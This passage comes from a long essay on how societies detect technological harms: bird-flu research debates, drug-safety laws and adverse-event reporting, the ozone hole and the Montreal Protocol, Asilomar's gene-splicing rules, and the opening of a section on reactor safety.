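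Opponents doubted that health services could use the information. Many of the countries with infected poultry tested few samples and took months to report the results, and flu vaccines took around six months to make, so a population could not be protected as quickly as software can be patched. The opponents also had a good answer to the argument about simultaneous discovery. Both laboratories were among the most skilled in the world, so their success was weak evidence of what a small group with bad intentions could do. Publication also could not be undone, and such a group's chances would improve as laboratory techniques got cheaper.

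A separate argument, about whether anyone should do such experiments at all, concerned accidents in the laboratory and the rules for containing them.

Supporters later cited Cambodia, where in 2013 scientists recognised some of the same changes in viruses from patients and considered them when choosing a strain for vaccine preparation. Critics answered that the rising number of human cases there would have been reason enough. Nobody is known to have used the mousepox or flu papers to cause harm, but few people have ever had both the ability and the wish to do so. The lack of known harm is therefore weak evidence about how much the papers would help someone who had both.

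## Medicines: what trials and patient reports detect

Health services could do little with the bird flu papers, but they have decades of practice learning from harmful medicines. After disasters, governments in most rich countries began requiring companies to test new medicines on people before selling them, and regulators began collecting reports from the doctors and patients who use them.

### Two disasters and the laws that followed

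In 1937 a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a sweet chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, smell and appearance but not whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to. The medicine killed more than 100 people that autumn, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

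The company could have found the poison before anyone died by testing the drug on a few animals. Thalidomide's harm was harder to detect. The German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in October 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. If taken within a particular period of a few weeks in early pregnancy, it disrupted the growth of the baby's limbs and organs. More than 10,000 babies worldwide had missing or shortened limbs or other severe defects. Companies didn't routinely test drugs on pregnant animals then, and researchers later found that rats and mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than people.

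Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of safety. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug for months. She then asked the American company to show that the drug wouldn't harm a fetus. Public use in Britain helped to protect Americans, though it had revealed nerve damage and not the more serious harm to fetuses. Some Americans took the drug anyway, because the company had given doctors more than two million tablets to try on their patients.

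In 1962 Congress required companies to prove with controlled trials that a new drug worked. It also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA hadn't objected in time. The 1962 law was an odd response to thalidomide, which was an effective sedative whose danger the 1938 law already covered.

Governments also began to collect spontaneous reports, in which patients, doctors or companies report, unsolicited, that a medicine may have caused harm. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first national schemes in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, and the World Health Organization started an international programme.

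### Whether the 1962 law delayed useful drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done patients more harm than good. Companies introduced more than forty new drugs a year in the United States in the decade or so before the law, and only about sixteen a year afterwards. Peltzman used the size of the market to estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He found little sign that drugs introduced before the law had been less effective than those introduced after it. He estimated that the net harm to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their prescriptions.

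This is a quantified version of Wildavsky's objection to "trial without error." Reports include the victims of a harmful drug but not people who die because a good drug arrived two years late. A regulator can therefore expect more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which hadn't passed the same law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Britain's regulation was changing too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Peltzman was right that the law reduced the number of new drugs and overestimated by how much.

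The older drugs may also have been worse than he thought. After 1962 the FDA had expert panels review about 3,400 drugs introduced under the 1938 law, and it eventually judged around 1,000 of them ineffective. Removing an ineffective drug spares patients its side effects, a benefit that is easy to overlook because nobody knows beforehand which ineffective drugs are dangerous. Controlled trials also sometimes reveal harms nobody was looking for.

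### Why trials miss rare harms

Companies usually test a new drug on dozens of people, then hundreds, then perhaps a few thousand. If 3,000 people take it and none suffers liver failure, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing at all in a group that size.

One person falling ill after taking a drug is weak evidence that the drug caused the illness, since people also fall ill for other reasons. Researchers compare people who take the drug with similar people who don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug doubles the risk of an illness, they need about 235,000 people in each group if 1 person in 10,000 would get the illness anyway, but only about 2,300 if 1 in 100 would. Trials are therefore much better at finding an increase in a common illness than in a rare one.

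RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In the trials before its approval in 1998, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 given a placebo developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Chance could easily have produced that difference, but the vaccine did cause the condition, in about one infant in 10,000.

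The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants in a trial, mainly to rule out a risk of that size, and found no increase in intussusception. After approval, much larger studies found that these vaccines also cause it, in roughly 1 to 5 infants per 100,000. At that rate, the about 30,000 vaccinated infants in each trial would have had between zero and two extra cases.

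Trials are limited by their length and by who takes part, as well as by their size. Most last months, and they usually exclude pregnant women and many people with several illnesses, although doctors will later prescribe the drug to some of them. Even today, a drug that harmed babies as thalidomide did would probably pass trials on adults, and regulators would depend on animal tests to catch it.

### How reports become a signal

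The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Signal management* describes a safety signal as information about an adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that needs further investigation. One way to find signals among millions of reports is to look for reactions that people report unusually often for one drug. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed a simple measure of this from UK reports in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. The ratio compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs.

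| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about the new drug and 0.5% of the reports about the others. The proportional reporting ratio is

(20 / 1,000) ÷ (500 / 100,000) = 4

With only 20 cases, chance could have affected the ratio, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.2. EMA uses this ratio to screen EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected reactions. One study in EMA's catalogue counted a signal if the lower end of the interval was above 1 and there were at least three reports, so this result would count as a signal.

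Regulators find the ratio useful because they can calculate it without knowing how many people took the drug. For the same reason, it doesn't measure risk. A drug that caused every kind of reaction ten times as often as other drugs would have a ratio of 1 for every reaction. A drug with very few side effects could have a high ratio for headaches because people had little else to report.

A person therefore has to examine each signal. When Evans and colleagues tried their method on 15 newly marketed drugs, it produced 481 signals. About 70% were already known reactions, 13% were probably due to the illness being treated, and the remaining 17% needed investigation. The large share of known reactions showed that the method could find real ones.

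### Missing reports and sudden floods

Most harm from medicines is never reported to the regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had not. For specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was still 85%. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a Canadian study found that only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis had been reported to the national scheme. This illness is usually a reaction to a medicine and causes large areas of skin to die and peel off, so doctors can hardly have missed it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that earlier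 research strongly linked under-reporting to health workers' knowledge and attitudes.

If doctors failed to report the same share of every reaction, the proportional reporting ratio would stay the same, because every number in the table would shrink by the same proportion. Missing reports cause larger errors in estimates of the total number of cases. In the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported, so one report could represent anywhere from about 6 cases to 50.

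Publicity distorts the ratio without changing how dangerous the drug is. Suppose a television programme claims that the new drug in the table causes headaches, and 4,000 users report one. The 20 reports of liver failure now make up only 0.4% of the drug's total, so the ratio falls to 0.8 and the signal disappears. If the programme was about liver failure instead and prompted 60 more people to report it, the ratio would rise to 15.

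In 2007, a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand. The national scheme for reporting side effects had received 14 reports about the medicine in thirty years. After heavy media coverage, it received about 1,400 in eighteen months, although tests found the active ingredient unchanged. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but the two-thousandfold rise in the rate of reporting reflects the news coverage more than the tablets.

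### What regulators learned after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's strongest kind) and the agency's public safety announcements. These 123 events affected 71 drugs, or 32%. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

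Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the usual correction was new advice to doctors and patients, which helps only if they follow it. Downing told Pharmacy Times that the many new warnings showed the FDA was taking its responsibility seriously, and that many patients take a drug before its risks become clear. The count alone can't show whether the FDA approved too many risky drugs or monitored them unusually well.

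Drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated route, which accepts earlier and less direct evidence of benefit, had 2.2 times as many safety events as other drugs. This measures one side of Peltzman's trade-off. But these drugs often treat serious illnesses and so may be harsher, which means speed may not explain the whole difference. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, perhaps because reviewers finish quickly when the evidence is clear.

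A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. It also counted ordinary additions to a drug's list of warnings, which made up most of the total, so the figure doesn't show that accelerated approval has become riskier since Downing's period.

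The most harmful drugs took much longer to deal with. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched for every medicine withdrawn in any country because of side effects and found 462 between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason.

| Median delay | All 462 medicines | The 286 launched after 1960 |
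|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report of harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The delays look shorter for newer drugs, partly because the list doesn't yet include newer drugs that will be withdrawn later. A drug launched in 2005 could appear in a list ending in 2013 only if it was withdrawn within eight years, while a drug from 1955 had almost sixty. Onakpoya and his colleagues found that when harms were reported sooner, the time from report to withdrawal was no shorter.

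Regulators and companies had mostly acted on weak evidence. In 71% of cases the best available evidence was case reports or similar studies, although the share was 35% for the 26 withdrawn drugs launched from 2000 to 2008. Countries also disagreed, with 179 of the 462 medicines withdrawn in only one country and 43 withdrawn worldwide. African countries withdrew far fewer than countries elsewhere, and Onakpoya and his colleagues think harmful drugs probably stay on sale there for longer.

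Some withdrawals are mistakes. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, an American drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it because people had sued, claiming it caused birth defects. Many studies found no such effect, and thirty years later the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again.

### Five harms compared

The time it takes to catch a harmful medicine has varied from a few weeks to a few decades. The last column of the table shows the time from the start of use to the first official restriction or withdrawal in a major market.

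| Medicine | Harm | How common it is otherwise | Delay before it appears | Time to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Missing or shortened limbs in babies | Extremely rare | Up to 8 months | 4 years (1957–61) |
| RotaShield vaccine | Blocked bowel in infants | About 1 infant in 2,000 a year | Mostly under 2 weeks | 11 months (1998–99) |
| Adenovirus Covid vaccines | Clots in unusual places, with a low platelet count | Almost unknown | About 1 to 4 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks (2021) |
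| Rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller | Heart attacks | Very common | Any time during use | 5 years (1999–2004) |
| DES, a synthetic hormone | Vaginal cancer in the daughters of users | Almost unknown in young women | About 14 to 22 years | 24 years (1947–71) |

Thalidomide caused birth defects so unusual that a doctor could go a whole career without seeing them, yet it took four years to find the cause. Mothers had taken the drug months before the birth, often without a prescription, and nobody was counting birth defects across West Germany. In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, began asking mothers what they had taken. He telephoned the manufacturer, Grünenthal, with his suspicion, and the company withdrew the drug within two weeks. Affected babies were born for about eight more months, because their mothers had already taken it.

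In July 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published 15 reports of intussusception in infants given the RotaShield vaccine and recommended postponing further doses. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC runs with the FDA. By then, infants had received about 1.5 million doses. At the usual rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year, about 14 cases would have occurred by chance within a week of a dose. The 15 reports were worrying, even though they barely exceeded that number, because VAERS normally receives a small fraction of cases and because the illness tended to start within days of vaccination. A later comparison of infants with and without the condition found that the risk was more than twenty times higher in the two weeks after the first dose.

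**Adenovirus vaccines.** Some people who received the AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccines developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low platelet count. Platelets help blood to clot, so the combination baffled doctors. Denmark paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021, nine weeks after the first doses in Britain. The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April, after six cases among 6.8 million doses. The eventual count for that vaccine was about one case per 300,000 doses. One of the roughly 22,000 people vaccinated in its trial had such a clot, but investigators couldn't tell whether the vaccine was responsible. Publishing the cases also helped patients, because German and Norwegian doctors found that the illness resembled a rare reaction to heparin, a standard treatment for clots, and warned other doctors against using heparin to treat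 it.

**Rofecoxib.** In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made rofecoxib, argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. It withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. In that trial, 46 people taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 taking a placebo. Later that year, researchers who combined the results of earlier trials concluded that the danger had been clear since the end of 2000.

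Doctors prescribed the hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. A trial of more than 1,600 women in Chicago found in 1953 that it didn't work, but doctors went on prescribing it. In the late 1960s doctors at a Boston hospital saw several young women with a vaginal cancer that normally affects much older women, and the mother of one of them mentioned that she had taken DES. Arthur Herbst and his colleagues then compared eight patients with 32 other young women. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other women's had. In November 1971 the FDA advised against using DES in pregnancy. By then millions of women and their children had been exposed to the drug, though the cancer affected only about one exposed daughter in a thousand.

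### Why rofecoxib was harder to catch than RotaShield

What matters in these cases is how many people would have fallen ill by coincidence. That number is roughly

users × usual rate of the illness × length of time in which the harm can appear

If the bowel condition normally affects 50 in 100,000 infants a year, about 19 cases would occur by coincidence in the two weeks after a million first doses of RotaShield. The vaccine would add about 100, making the total six times the usual number. Although the condition wasn't especially rare over a whole year, so few cases were expected in any fortnight that a cluster soon after vaccination pointed to the vaccine.

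Suppose a million older people take a painkiller for a year, 1% of them would have had a heart attack anyway, and the drug raises that risk by half. There would be 10,000 coincidental heart attacks and 5,000 caused by the drug. The painkiller does fifty times as much harm as the vaccine, but it makes an already common event only 50% more common. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see one extra heart attack every four years, would blame age, smoking or cholesterol, and usually wouldn't think to report it.

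EMA's screening has the same bias by design. The agency keeps a list of designated medical events, which are serious conditions that medicines often cause, and its reviewers look at reports of these whatever the statistics show. The list sensibly leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, because reviewers would otherwise have to examine too many coincidental cases, but this means it couldn't have helped with rofecoxib.

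Long delays let harm accumulate before anyone detects it. DES caused a cancer in some daughters of women who took it, and the cancer was so rare in young women that eight patients were enough to identify it. By then, doctors had been prescribing the drug for decades and, as with the committed-harm calculation, most of the injury had already happened. Harms that are both common and delayed are the hardest to detect. Later studies found that the mothers had roughly 30% more breast cancer than other women decades after taking DES, an increase no doctor could have noticed from their own patients.

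### Randomised trials and health records

The best way to find out whether a drug raises the rate of a common illness is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. The two groups should be alike in age, smoking and everything else, so a difference in heart attacks larger than chance would produce must come from the drug. A trial of about 2,600 people was enough to settle whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks.

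Such trials have to be long, and they depend on people continuing to take the drug. After the rofecoxib withdrawal, researchers compared celecoxib, a similar painkiller, with two older ones in about 24,000 patients. The results, published in 2016, ten years after the trial began, suggested that celecoxib at moderate doses was no worse for the heart than the older drugs. More than two thirds of the patients had stopped taking their assigned drug, which tends to hide any difference.

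Trials that look for harm can also reveal benefits. In 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to check that the drugs didn't damage the heart. One of the large trials that followed found that empagliflozin cut deaths from heart disease by more than a third. These trials are expensive and some probably delayed useful drugs, as Peltzman would have predicted, but without them doctors would have learned of this benefit much later or not at all.

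Health records are quicker and cover far more people. They show who took a drug, who didn't, and what happened to both groups, whether or not anybody suspected a link, so researchers can calculate rates, which they can't do from spontaneous reports. The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance and hospital records, and Sentinel Operations Center's *PDUFA VII Sentinel System Report* (2025) describes it as a complement to the agency's other monitoring. Earlier, David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues had studied the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan and linked rofecoxib to more heart disease than celecoxib. They estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The range is wide because it depends on assumptions about doses and on the risks found in trials.

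Records can mislead because doctors choose who gets a drug. For years, studies of records suggested that hormone replacement protected older women from heart disease. In 2002 a randomized trial of about 16,600 women found slightly more heart disease among those taking the hormones. The women who had chosen hormones in the earlier studies were probably richer and healthier to begin with. Records are therefore most reliable for large effects, or where researchers can compare the same person's risk just after a vaccine with their risk at other times. Without a trial, it is hard to be sure that a drug raises a common risk by 20% or 30%.

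Neither trials nor patient reports can shorten a twenty-year delay before harm appears, but researchers can keep a list of a trial's participants and return to them later. They did this with the Chicago women and their children, which let them compare the daughters of mothers who had taken DES with the daughters of mothers who had taken a placebo.

### Changes to reporting in 2025 and 2026

The United States and the European Union have both recently changed how they handle reports. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is replacing seven databases that together received about 6 million reports a year. The FDA says it will publish reports in real time, some of which previously came out quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch didn't change what companies have to report. Outsiders can now see clusters of reports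 sooner, along with rumours and coincidences, but the system still can't show how many people took a drug.

Companies in the European Union have had to monitor EudraVigilance for all their medicines since August 2025. Under a pilot that began in 2018, only the makers of certain listed drugs had to. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains that companies no longer notify regulators separately of each signal they confirm. They handle signals through their own procedures and report them in regular safety updates or by applying to change the product's information. More people now examine the data, but regulators rely more on companies, which have a financial reason to find an innocent explanation for a signal, as Merck did with naproxen.

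The US health department announced more contentious changes to vaccine reporting on 8 October (HHS, 2026). They include a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, a proposal to pay doctors for filing VAERS reports, a requirement for electronic health records to capture suspected reactions, and a way to file reports by phone. Alvarado (2026), in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*, describes Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary behind the plan, as a vaccine sceptic.

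In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, Jake Scott, a doctor, welcomed easier reporting but argued that the payments and the clinic would collect people's beliefs about what caused an illness without checking them. Recorded injuries would then rise whether or not vaccines were harming more people. He pointed out that the 15 RotaShield reports were useful because researchers followed up by comparing vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones.

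Scott is right about the risk. Paying for reports would reduce under-reporting, which is a real problem, but it would also make earlier and later reports impossible to compare, and it would make vaccines look worse in comparison with medicines whose reports are unpaid. Requiring health records could be the most valuable part of the plan if researchers use them to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. If officials only count the suspected reactions in those records, they will have a larger version of VAERS that still lacks a denominator.

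## Ozone, gene splicing and reactor design: fields that could not wait for accidents

The doctors who traced the harm done by DES started from eight patients. Other technologies can do harm that no doctor could trace to its source, or so much harm at once that nobody is willing to wait for the first case. Makers and regulators of chlorofluorocarbons, gene-spliced bacteria and nuclear reactors therefore needed other ways to learn what could go wrong.

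### A hazard that chemists found on paper

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers began putting in refrigerators in the 1930s and in spray cans around the time of the Second World War. They don't burn or react with a spray can's other contents. The refrigerants they replaced, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, were dangerous in a kitchen. After forty years of use, CFCs looked like a success for trial and error.

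In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, argued that this stability was the problem. In their theory, as Morone and Woodhouse describe it, winds carry CFCs up into the stratosphere, which can take ten years. Strong ultraviolet light there splits the CFCs and frees their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen, and one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. Molina and Rowland expected cases to rise by 2% for every 1% of ozone lost.

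No amount of public use would have revealed that the CFCs in aerosol sprays could cause skin cancer by depleting the ozone layer. Skin cancer is common anyway, and someone who developed it in 1990 couldn't have connected it to a stranger's hairspray in 1965.

Measuring the ozone wasn't much more help in the 1970s, because its level can change by a quarter from day to day and most scientists thought a loss wouldn't stand out until it reached about 5%. CFCs can last a century in the air, so much more loss would follow. Researchers instead tested the steps of the theory separately. Using weather balloons, they found CFCs in the stratosphere, in amounts that shrank with height, as expected if sunlight was destroying them. In the laboratory, ultraviolet light split chlorine from CFC molecules. Measurements from aircraft and balloons showed more hydrochloric acid, which free chlorine would form,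 in the upper atmosphere than lower down. Within about a year even the manufacturers conceded the first steps.

The CFC industry did not concede that the ozone loss would be large enough to matter, and US sales worth more than $400 million a year were at stake. The American Chemical Society objected to a rule based on "an unverified scientific prediction". In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most CFC spray cans but allowed CFCs in refrigerators, which had no good substitute. Morone and Woodhouse describe this as a way of buying time for research. Canada and the Nordic countries took similar steps, but most of Europe did not.

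The research then seemed to show that the danger was shrinking. These were the main estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose:

| Year of estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1974 | about 15% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 6–12% |
| 1983 | 2–4% |
| 1985 | about 15%, if use kept growing |

By early 1984, Morone and Woodhouse write, "it began to seem that the ozone controversy was over". Models of the atmosphere now included some two hundred chemical reactions, over twice as many as in 1974. An EPA plan to cap total CFC production drew about two thousand complaints and never took effect. The low estimates of ozone loss depended on a guess about future CFC sales, which chemists had no special ability to predict. The report with the lowest figures said that the loss could reach 10% by 2040 in some circumstances, but both it and the newspapers emphasised the smaller number.

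### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their base at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. The Survey had measured ozone there from the ground since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging it. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them.

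None of the models had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. They dealt mainly with reactions between gases and left out reactions on the surfaces of clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. Those reactions convert chlorine into a form that destroys ozone rapidly when sunlight returns in spring. Scientists had become more confident as they added gas reactions to the models, but the additions had not brought them closer to the cause.

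Morone and Woodhouse's chapter on ozone stops just before this discovery. They knew that the estimates had gone back up, and they suggested that the United States might have been wiser to take more precautions, so the hole doesn't refute them. But it weakens their more optimistic idea that regulators can take a cheap first precaution and then use research to decide whether to do more. A decade of good research had pointed to the wrong answer, and the EPA had relaxed partly because of it.

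Another of their ideas holds up better. They thought scientists following their own obscure interests formed an unplanned early warning system. Farman's group is an excellent example, though it also shows how thin such a system can be. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his prize lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had happened to use bromine in its products instead, he thought, ozone holes would have appeared everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before anyone knew how to look for them.

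### A treaty ahead of the proof

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while aircraft over Antarctica were still collecting the measurements that would tie the ozone hole to chlorine. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also committed them to regular scientific reviews, and as the evidence came in they tightened the rules, agreeing in 1992 to end almost all production by 1996. DuPont, the largest maker, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It helped that a few companies made most of the world's supply and were developing substitutes they could sell.

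The Montreal Protocol probably prevented a large loss of ozone. In 2009 NASA scientists modelled a world in which CFC use kept growing by 3% a year, and in that world about two thirds of the planet's ozone was gone by 2065.

Recovery is slow because the old CFCs are still in the air. Over Antarctica, the amount of ozone-destroying chemicals has come about a third of the way back down from its peak around 2000. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full successor to that assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

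Single years are a poor guide to this trend. The hole in 2025 was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade and, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, the seventh largest since 1979. Scientists attribute its size mainly to a strong ring of winds that kept the air over the pole unusually cold. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, as saying it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level. The treaty's effect is therefore easy to miss without a model of the weather.

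Some of the remaining emissions come from a gap in the treaty. Factories may still use ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products, because the negotiators expected this use to decline and only about 0.5% to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study that found use had risen by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% leaks. Together these make the leaks about nineteen times as large as they would be if use had stayed constant and 0.5% leaked. The study estimated that recovery outside the polar regions could come about seven years later as a result, in about 2073. The UN's date is 2040, so the two must define recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

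Monitoring can still catch errors like these before they do visible harm. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries claimed to have stopped making it. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. China's government increased its inspections, and the emissions fell. Scientists might not have discovered this if the factories had been far from any station. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. In November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on arrangements for new stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

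### Gene splicing behind two barriers

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. A colleague worried that the bacteria might escape and spread the genes, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1974 the technique of joining DNA from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA, had become easy enough for many laboratories to use. Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked colleagues around the world to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

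About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed with gene splicing. They agreed to restart most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and not to do a few of the experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into rules in 1976.

The rules relied on two barriers. Physical containment had four levels, from good practice at an ordinary workbench to sealed rooms with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment meant using organisms that couldn't live outside the laboratory. The main organism was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been in laboratories since the 1920s and no longer survived well in people. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama weakened it further, so that it needed nutrients it couldn't find in the gut and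 died on contact with bile.

For riskier experiments, the NIH wanted a strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory and pass on the added DNA. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion cells, so spilling a litre could still leave 10,000 survivors. The experiments therefore needed both rooms that made escapes rare and bacteria weak enough that a small escape was unlikely to matter.

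Scientists then tried to produce the accident they feared. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 in a maximum-containment laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice that swallowed them did not become infected. Some injected preparations did cause infections, but far less readily than the virus itself. A group of 27 scientists, mostly virologists, met at Ascot in England in 1978 and concluded that putting viral genes into K-12 was no riskier than handling the virus, and usually safer.

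The NIH loosened its gene-splicing rules in steps. It cut the requirements for work with the bacterium E. coli K-12 to the lowest level in 1978 and exempted most K-12 experiments in 1981. By spring 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment.

The NIH's regulation of gene splicing was still trial and error. The NIH permitted an experiment, looked at what happened, and changed the policy. If it had misjudged an experiment, the likely result would have been a dead culture or an infected mouse in a sealed room. Wildavsky feared that a rule against error would stop people from trying new things, but these precautions limited the size of an error without forbidding the trial. Morone and Woodhouse say the same approach wouldn't work for reactors, since nobody can repeatedly cause a small, safe version of the worst accident.

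The tests were also much better evidence than the clean record, because they showed why illness was unlikely. But since the danger turned out to be small, the episode can't show how well these barriers would have contained a dangerous organism, or whether scientists would have kept to the rules for long if the tests had gone badly.

### Who decided at Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and that they were making public policy in private. The people at Asilomar were mostly specialists who wanted to do the experiments. They left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety, which they were best equipped to discuss. The NIH then funded the research and regulated it, and its rules didn't bind private companies. Morone and Woodhouse also list complaints that testing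 could have been more thorough, that the NIH could have kept the burden of proof on the researchers for longer, and that people outside science could have had more power earlier.

When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory for gene-splicing research in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the work and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. The board heard months of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead, with a few precautions beyond those of the NIH.

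Defenders of Asilomar can say that ordinary citizens reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. That is a fair point about safety, though it also shows that consulting the public need not have been much of a burden. It doesn't answer Kennedy's complaint about who had the right to accept the risk, or help with the subjects Asilomar left out, where people disagree about values as well as facts.

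### Reactors that nobody could test to destruction

When operators shut down a nuclear reactor, the fuel goes on producing heat. A large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat still makes about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and, a day later, more than 10. This heat can melt the fuel if water stops reaching it. Nobody could melt a full-sized reactor near a city to see how far the radioactive material would spread, so engineers had to design against an accident they had never seen.

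Reactor designers left safety margins, such as running the fuel well below the temperature that would damage it. They provided several redundant pumps and generators for each essential job. In most Western designs, they also put the reactor inside a thick concrete containment building, meant to hold the steam if the largest pipe broke.

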